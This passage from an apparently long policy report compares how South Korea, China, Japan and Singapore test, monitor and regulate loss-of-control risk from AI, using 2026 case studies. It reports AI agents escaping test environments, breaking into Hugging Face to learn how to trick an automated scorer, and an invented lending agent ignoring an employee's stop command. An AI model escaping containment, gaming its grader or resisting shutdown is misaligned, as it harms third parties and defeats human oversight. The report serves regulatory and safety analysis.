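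That judgement uses the institute's demanding definition of loss of control, so smaller failures, such as the escapes of the same summer, do not contradict it. The institute also calls assessment in this area "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Tests can measure parts of the problem, such as replication or resistance to shutdown, but someone still has to judge how those parts might combine.

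Testing a single model would miss some routes to losing control. People might deliberately release highly independent agents, and the institute notes that existing agents have already earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Institutions might also gradually hand over decisions to AI without any one system disobeying.

The institute's research priorities include clear red lines that testers can apply in practice, and secure facilities for outside testers. Ideally, the testers could not copy the model's parameters, which would protect trade secrets, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, which would make it harder to prepare a model for particular questions. Another priority is a way for authorities to learn when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold. That would address the main gap in China's Interim Measures, but the Consensus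 is a research agenda and does not require it.

### Test results from China

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers. It gives each model a separate risk index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The platform's main advantage over one-off tests is that it tracks changes over time.

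Its first report, from late 2025, found record levels in all four areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest loss-of-control index reached by any model rose 50% in a year. The rise was 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

These percentages track the highest index so far, which can never fall, so one reckless release can raise it even if every other model improves. Differences between companies were large. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in every area. Since they were also among the most capable models, the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability.

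Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced in May that the report for the first quarter of 2026 had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that companies know how to train a model to refuse a question about explosives, and can check the result in an afternoon. It is harder to train a model to stay honest and obedient throughout a long task, and customers are less likely to notice if a company fails to do so.

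Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increases were much larger than those in 2025, though the new version's methods could account for part of them. The threshold is a warning level on Concordia AI's own scale, and no Chinese rule refers to it.

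#### A laboratory's red lines

Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that also builds models, has a more explicit system. Its risk framework, written with Concordia AI, covers seven areas, four of which bear directly on control: self-replication, strategic deception, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the framework treats as intolerable. The lines create three zones:

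- in the green zone, developers can release a model and keep monitoring it;
- in the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control the release;
- in the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

Few other systems in the region link a test result so directly to a decision to stop. In the first round of tests, in 2025, every model was in the green or yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added tests of deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and suggested ways to reduce the risks. But the laboratory only recommends stopping at the red zone, so a developer could still release a model that reached it.

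#### The industry ministry's think tank

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has more influence over national standards. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Testers without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

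These tests measured misuse and faulty code, not whether a model would resist its own operator, so even the "controllable" rating does not show whether an operator could shut a model down. In its accompanying report, CAICT links loss of control to artificial general intelligence and gives it medium-to-low priority. It considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring. The escapes of 2026 make that ranking harder to defend, at least for the smaller forms of the problem.

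CAICT found that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. The national standard supporting the Interim Measures also focuses on such compliance.

### The Japanese and South Korean institutes

Japan has the region's most practical advice on testing agents. On 7 July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.20 of *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, its guide to evaluating AI safety. The new version adds a chapter on observing and controlling agents. The guide is a reference for companies that develop or provide AI.

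The guide groups the checks under prevention, observation and control. Prevention means limiting in advance what an agent can do. Observation means continuously monitoring the whole system for problems, such as an agent acting beyond its authority. Control means being able to stop or correct the agent once someone detects a problem. The guide gives most weight to observation and control, on the assumption that some problems will get past prevention.

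| | Examples of what a company should check |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The agent has access only to the data and tools it needs, and can't carry out file operations without permission |
| Observation | The company can detect high-risk actions, tampering with the agent's memory, and a gradual drift away from the user's original goal |
| Control | A person can step in and stop the agent when a high-risk action looks abnormal or the agent has drifted from its goal |

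The guide gives deleting files as an example of a high-risk action. A test based on this list would have had a good chance of catching both faults in Summer Yue's case: the lost instruction and the lack of a working way to stop the agent.

The guide recommends two technical evaluations, which companies should repeat during development and supply. The first checks design documents and permission settings against the requirements. The second runs the agent in conditions close to real use, with simulated attacks, to confirm that a person can intervene. The guide also recommends that companies be able to see the reasoning text an agent produces, but acknowledges a view that they shouldn't store it. It suggests encrypting the text and decrypting it only after something goes wrong.

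The guide includes a check on whether an agent that operates machinery could bypass the machine's own safety devices. It also recommends keeping track of how many agents are running, which could help a company notice unexpected copies on its own systems. But the chapter has no test of whether a model can copy itself, and it sets no pass mark or maximum time for a stop.

Companies are generally expected to evaluate their own systems, starting with the people who build or supply them. According to the guide, experts outside the project can be more objective, and third-party testing is likely to grow.

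In 2025, South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, joined its counterparts in Japan, Singapore, Britain and elsewhere in an exercise on testing agents. The exercise covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. These topics overlap with loss of control, since an agent that leaks data may be acting outside its instructions, but testing for them doesn't show whether a model would resist correction.

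### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Some developers have published policies that state which test results would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies. Naver, the South Korean internet company, is the only one from East or Southeast Asia.

Naver's 2024 framework names loss of control as one of two main risks, alongside misuse. The company plans to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. A fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. But a model might gain a worrying ability after an increase much smaller than sixfold. Naver itself decides whether a system is too risky and whether to restrict access or hold back the release.

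In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to test their models for serious threats and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The commitments don't specify a test result at which a company must stop, so it would be hard to show that one had broken them.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay

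The Chinese developer Z.ai went further in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

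The danger of misuse by hackers prompted the delay, although skill at cyberattacks could also help a model escape control. China's generative AI rules did not require the delay. Its benefits were also limited. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication, so anyone could then remove the safeguards added during those two weeks. The partners' head start may have been more useful, because the flaws they fixed in that time stayed fixed.

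#### How much company thresholds are worth

The outside review *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies usually described research they hoped to do.

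The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, and that existing measures would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. Alibaba and DeepSeek were two of the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. A company that publishes little may also score lower than its internal practices deserve, though outsiders can hardly rely on precautions they can't see.

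Companies' thresholds also differ so much that third parties struggle to compare them or verify that a model has crossed one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a method for setting common minimum thresholds, partly to prevent a race to the bottom. A threshold offers little protection if the company can rewrite it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold.

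### What a bad result requires

The table includes the laws from earlier sections under which a test result can matter.

| Test or threshold | What the law requires after a bad result |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment by a developer covered by South Korea's Article 32 | The developer must reduce the risk and submit its results to the minister; no automatic delay or stop |
| Vietnam's assessment of listed high-risk systems | Once the duties apply, the system can't enter service until it meets the requirements, including a means for people to intervene |
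| China's tests for public generative AI services | The provider may be unable to complete its filing, but the tests concern content |
| Concordia AI's platform, Shanghai AI Lab's red line and CAICT's ratings | Nothing |
| Japan's evaluation guide | Nothing |
| The Singapore Consensus | Nothing; it is a research agenda |
| Naver's framework, the Chinese commitments and Z.ai's assessment | Nothing; each company decides whether to delay or stop |

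South Korea's rule has the most direct effect on frontier models. If a covered developer's model disabled a shutdown mechanism in a test, the developer would have identified a risk and would have to address it, even if nobody had been harmed. But developers choose their own tests. A developer that never tested shutdown would have no bad result to submit, although the minister could ask whether it had really identified its model's risks.

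If Shanghai AI Lab or a foreign institute published a worrying result for a model sold in South Korea, the minister might suspect that the developer had neglected its duties and open an investigation. Japan's government could only study the result and advise the developer.

A published result might also matter in court, for example when Chinese judges decide whether a company was at fault. If a company knew its agent had resisted shutdown in tests and sold it unchanged, it would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

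Some Chinese experts want to give the authorities stronger powers. *AI Safety in China #24* describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who proposes letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. A report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting deployment.

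If such powers were linked to test results, and a bad result could halt a product worth billions of dollars, developers would have a strong reason to choose easy tests or to train their models to do well on the tests they expected. The law would therefore need to guard against this, for instance by letting independent testers choose the questions and requiring developers to disclose every failure.

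## How would each regime have handled the AI escapes of 2026?

None of the four main regimes would clearly have prevented the AI escapes of 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest for the developer of a very large model, while Singapore's banking rules would produce the fastest report if a bank lost control of an agent. Most of the provisions are clear enough, but applying them to these events requires legal inference, and some inferences are much more certain than others.

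### Case 1: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using problems so hard that some may have no solution. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and intended the models to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

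METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied the agents' records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they found 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

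The dates matter for the legal questions. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some unauthorised internet access. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, and the tests resumed once the security team had made repairs. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

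For about a week, OpenAI could not correct its agents because it did not know what they were doing. A legal power to order a shutdown would have been useless then, but a duty to monitor internal tests, or to act on the warning signs from May, might have helped.

#### Internal use and training compute

Suppose OpenAI had been based in each of the four countries in turn. It is unclear whether South Korea's Act would have covered the research model. A February 2026 note by the law firm Shin & Kim describes the duties as applying when an operator *provides* high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, and OpenAI had not provided this model to anyone. But some of the agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The Act's duty to manage risks over the whole life cycle would be much easier to apply to Sol than to the research model. A developer based abroad could also object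 that the Act covers foreign systems only if they affect users or markets in South Korea, as Cooley notes.

China's Interim Measures would not have applied, because they exclude development that offers no service to the public. This is the most certain of the four readings. A Chinese ethics committee would probably have had to review the research, but only certain high-risk work also needs review by outside experts, and a hacking test may not qualify. In Japan, OpenAI would have been covered as a company that develops AI products, but its only duty would have been to cooperate with the government. Singapore's framework also seems to cover internal agents. It recommends limits on access, alerts and a way to terminate an agent, which would all have been useful here, but following it is voluntary.

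Training compute alone would not have created a duty in any of the four countries. Only South Korea uses a compute threshold, and a model must also meet its conditions on technology and risk. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for its training compute. If the model was above 10^26 operations, it had probably passed that point before the July tests, since the training runs began in May and June. The risk condition is harder to judge, but a model that can break into well-defended computers could plausibly endanger lives, for instance by attacking a hospital.

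If all the conditions held and the Act covered internal use, the developer would have been required, before the attack, to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to reduce the risks it identified. Such a system should pick up evidence like the unauthorised internet access in May. This is the strongest argument for South Korea's approach, though it depends on an unsettled reading of who counts as an operator.

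#### Whether OpenAI had to report

South Korea's incident-reporting deadlines come from the ministry's draft notice, which may not be in force. Under that draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and so affected its rights. The unauthorised internet access in May would probably not have required a report, since it had not yet harmed anyone.

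The draft requires a first report within 24 hours of the operator becoming aware of an incident. That report would have been due on 20 July if the alert of 19 July counted as awareness, or on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public, if awareness meant confirmation, as BSA would prefer. The final report, with the cause and a plan to prevent a repeat, would have been due 15 days later, on 4 or 5 August. OpenAI published its full technical report three weeks after that, on 26 August. This gives some support to BSA's complaint that 15 days is too short, although a report to a ministry can be less polished than a public one.

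A bigger weakness is that the deadline starts only once the developer knows of an incident, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report. BSA asks the ministry not to hold a company liable for failing to report something that nobody could reasonably have known. That is fair in principle, but the exception would be hard to apply here. Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The ministry would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have concluded from those signals.

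BSA also wants companies to be able to meet their duties through their existing cybersecurity procedures, because many AI incidents are already security incidents. The events of early July show a danger in this: a procedure built to find and close security holes may not prompt anyone to ask why a model was looking for them. OpenAI's security team dealt with the problem it could see and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know how the agents were communicating. Within days the agents were attacking other companies.

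The other three countries' AI rules would not have required OpenAI to report. China's guidelines on emergency response recommend procedures for AI incidents, and its Cybersecurity Law might require a report after a break-in, though that is much less certain. In Singapore, Hugging Face might have had to report a breach of personal data. That duty would fall on the company holding the data, not on the developer whose agents took it.

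#### Who could have ordered a halt

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the minister could have ordered a suspension only after investigating and confirming a breach. Singapore has the clearest power, because the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without lawful authority, and the Cybersecurity Act lets officials order someone to stop an activity in serious cases. Japan might have used its 2025 cyber-defence legislation, but it is unclear whether officials could use it against a company's own test computers. Chinese officials could probably act under the Cybersecurity Law, but not under the Interim Measures. In all four countries, officials would first have had to find out where the attack came from, which OpenAI itself did not do until 20 July.

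### Case 2: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 6 August, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, said that K3 had escaped a test environment developed by Britain's AI Security Institute and reached information outside it. Frontier Security also warned that other models with similar access could probably do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. This suggests that the escape was partly due to the test environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that K3 did not try to break into other organisations' websites.

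A private company therefore reported the escape, although a public institute had built the environment. On 23 July, the institute and its American counterpart published an official finding about K3, but on a different question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could hack.

K3 did considerably worse than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop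 it from attempting offensive operations.

These results make Frontier Security's description of K3 as "a very good hacking model" look somewhat exaggerated. But they don't contradict the report of an escape, because a model can leave a badly sealed environment without being a very good hacker.

#### Would a foreign finding count?

A foreign finding would not automatically create a duty under any of the four regimes, but officials could use it in different ways.

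In South Korea, Article 32 would apply only if K3 met its conditions. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), but the total does not show whether it is above the compute threshold. With 28 trillion training tokens, the usual approximation gives 10^26 operations only if about 600 billion parameters are active for each token:

6 × 6 × 10^11 × 2.8 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

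That is roughly a fifth of K3's parameters, and many models of this size activate a much smaller share. K3 may therefore be below the threshold, though more training data or heavy later training could push it over.

If K3 were covered, Moonshot would have to take the findings into account when assessing and reducing risks. The minister can investigate a suspected breach, and the provisions DLA Piper and Shin & Kim describe do not appear to require that the evidence come from a Korean body, so a British finding could probably start an investigation. But the escape itself would probably not be reportable, even under the draft notice, because it infringed nobody's rights.

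Kim Sung-won's pending bill on high-risk models takes a different approach. According to Ahn Se-jun, its sponsors introduced it on 3 August, three days before Frontier Security's announcement, and argue that current law has no separate system for managing such models and responding to their cyber threats. The state could naturally consider an official foreign assessment as evidence when designating a model.

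China's rules actually apply to Moonshot, at least where it offers K3 to the public in mainland China. The escape involved no illegal content, so the Interim Measures would probably not require the company to stop anything. Framework 3.0, published the following month, lists such escapes as a concern, but it is only advisory. Chinese officials may consider a foreign report but are not obliged to.

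The finding might matter more in a Chinese court, where judges may give protection to free software. It is uncertain whether model weights count as open-source code. If they do, a developer that knew of an escape and did not tell users would have a weaker claim to that protection.

Japan's law is the clearest on evidence from other countries. Officials could study the finding under Article 16 even though K3 had harmed nobody. They might well hear of it early, since Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) lists closer international cooperation as one of the institute's main activities. They could then advise Moonshot and Japanese companies that use K3, but neither would have to follow it.

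In Singapore, the finding would mainly matter to organisations that deploy K3. It seems safe to read the framework as recommending that they reconsider the agent's access and run their own tests, particularly if Moonshot told them little about the problem. The framework makes no recommendations to Moonshot as the model's developer.

#### Shutdown after publication

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no single action can shut down every copy. Moonshot could stop its own chatbot and remove the official files. Companies that host models could delete their copies and refuse new ones. Each organisation that runs K3 could stop its own agents. None of these steps would affect a copy on a private computer whose owner wanted to keep it.

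South Korean and Chinese officials could suspend a company's service after a breach, while Japanese officials could only ask the company to suspend it. Singaporean officials could act against particular computers if someone used K3 in an unlawful attack. It is fairly certain that none of these officials could recall the model itself.

The official assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so Moonshot could still have held them back, but none of the four regimes would clearly have required it to delay because of the assessment. The weights were already public when Frontier Security made its announcement. A duty triggered by test results can prevent the publication of an open-weight model only if testers finish before the release and someone is required to act on the results.

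### Case 3: a bank's lending agent

In this invented case, a bank uses an AI agent to approve or reject loan applications and pay out the loans. The agent runs on a model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations and serves 40,000 customers. An employee orders it to stop, but it keeps approving loans until another employee cuts off its access to the payment system.

The model was trained with only 7% of the compute needed for South Korea's Article 32 to apply. Fine-tuning would have to use more than 13 times the original compute to reach the threshold, so the developer almost certainly has no duties under that article. The agent's field of use matters much more than its training compute.

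#### South Korea

Lending decisions are on the list of high-impact uses, and the agent makes them without a person's approval. In January the government said that no domestic service yet qualified as high-impact AI. But Jie reports that the government described the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors, including finance, and this agent fits that description well. The ministry is revising its guidelines, so the agent's classification could change in 2027.

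It is much less clear who has the duties. If the bank bought the agent, the ministry's guidelines seem to place them on the companies that developed and sold it, and to treat the bank as a user. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law journal article, has a heading that aptly describes the ministry's rulemaking on this point as "Tweaking Who Protects Whom". If the bank built the agent itself, it could use the gap lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out and argue that it provides loans, not AI. If that argument held, nobody would have a duty to oversee the agent, even though it would be high-impact AI.

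Lee Geun-woo advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and the documents behind it. That would help the bank show whether the seller had done its work. The bank's contract would also need to give it a working way to stop the agent in an emergency.

If a company counts as the operator, its failure to provide a working emergency stop would be good evidence that it had breached the duty of human oversight. This is an inference, because the guidelines only recommend one. The minister could then order the company to suspend or correct the violation. The Act would not require an incident report, and the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines until at least January 2027.

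#### China

The Interim Measures may cover the agent if it generates messages to the public, but they would not require the bank to stop it, because an unwanted loan approval is not illegal content. The number of customers makes no difference, because China's user thresholds apply only to companion services. Outside ethics review seems unlikely unless officials counted lending as a safety-sensitive setting.

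The May 2026 guidelines on agents fit more closely, because the agent exceeded its authorisation and finance is probably one of their sensitive or key sectors. But the guidelines impose no duties. The mandatory standard due around the end of 2027 probably would, since the agent serves the public. Until then, officials would need another law to order a halt. Customers or others harmed by the agent could sue the bank, which would have trouble explaining why it had relied on a stop command that did not work.

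#### Japan

As a business that uses AI, the bank must cooperate with the government, and the Guidelines for Business recommend that it keep the agent under human control. If the agent harmed customers' interests, officials could also examine whether running it without a reliable way to stop it was an inappropriate method. They could advise the bank to keep the agent offline, but nobody could order this under the Act. This reading is very likely correct.

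#### Singapore

Under the notice on technology risk, the bank would probably have to report the failure to MAS within an hour of discovering it, because unauthorised loan decisions for some of 40,000 customers could well count as a material effect on its service. The notice was not written for agents, so this is an inference. If the agent had approved only two or three loans, the bank could argue that the effect was not material.

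MAS's new AI guidelines would not yet help, because their first expectations take effect in October 2027. IMDA's voluntary framework recommends controlling an agent's access from outside, which is the measure that finally worked in this case.

Neither the notice nor the framework clearly lets officials order the agent stopped. MAS might be able to do so under its general powers over banks. Banking regulators in the other three countries might have similar powers, but these would come from banking law and depend on the bank's conduct, not on its agent's training compute or autonomy.

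### Which triggers create duties?

The table covers rules and guidance written for AI that applied in early December 2026. It leaves out general laws on banking, data, cybersecurity and products. "Binding duty" means that a trigger can help create a duty for some companies, though other conditions may also have to hold, and the duty may concern something other than loss of control.

South Korea's entry for user numbers, for example, concerns foreign companies appointing a local representative. Its entry for incidents refers to covered developers' duty to respond to them, since the reporting deadlines were only in a draft. China's binding entries come from expert ethics review in safety-sensitive settings, user thresholds for companion services, the duty to stop illegal content, and orders issued after a breach. Japan's duty to cooperate needs no particular trigger, so its entries reflect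 only guidance. Singapore recommends testing agents, but its framework doesn't include what should follow from a particular result.

| Trigger | South Korea | China | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | binding duty | none | none | none |
| Test result | binding duty | recommended | recommended | none |
| Field of use | binding duty | binding duty | recommended | recommended |
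| User numbers | binding duty | binding duty | none | none |
| Incident | binding duty | binding duty | recommended | recommended |
| Official finding | binding duty | binding duty | recommended | none |
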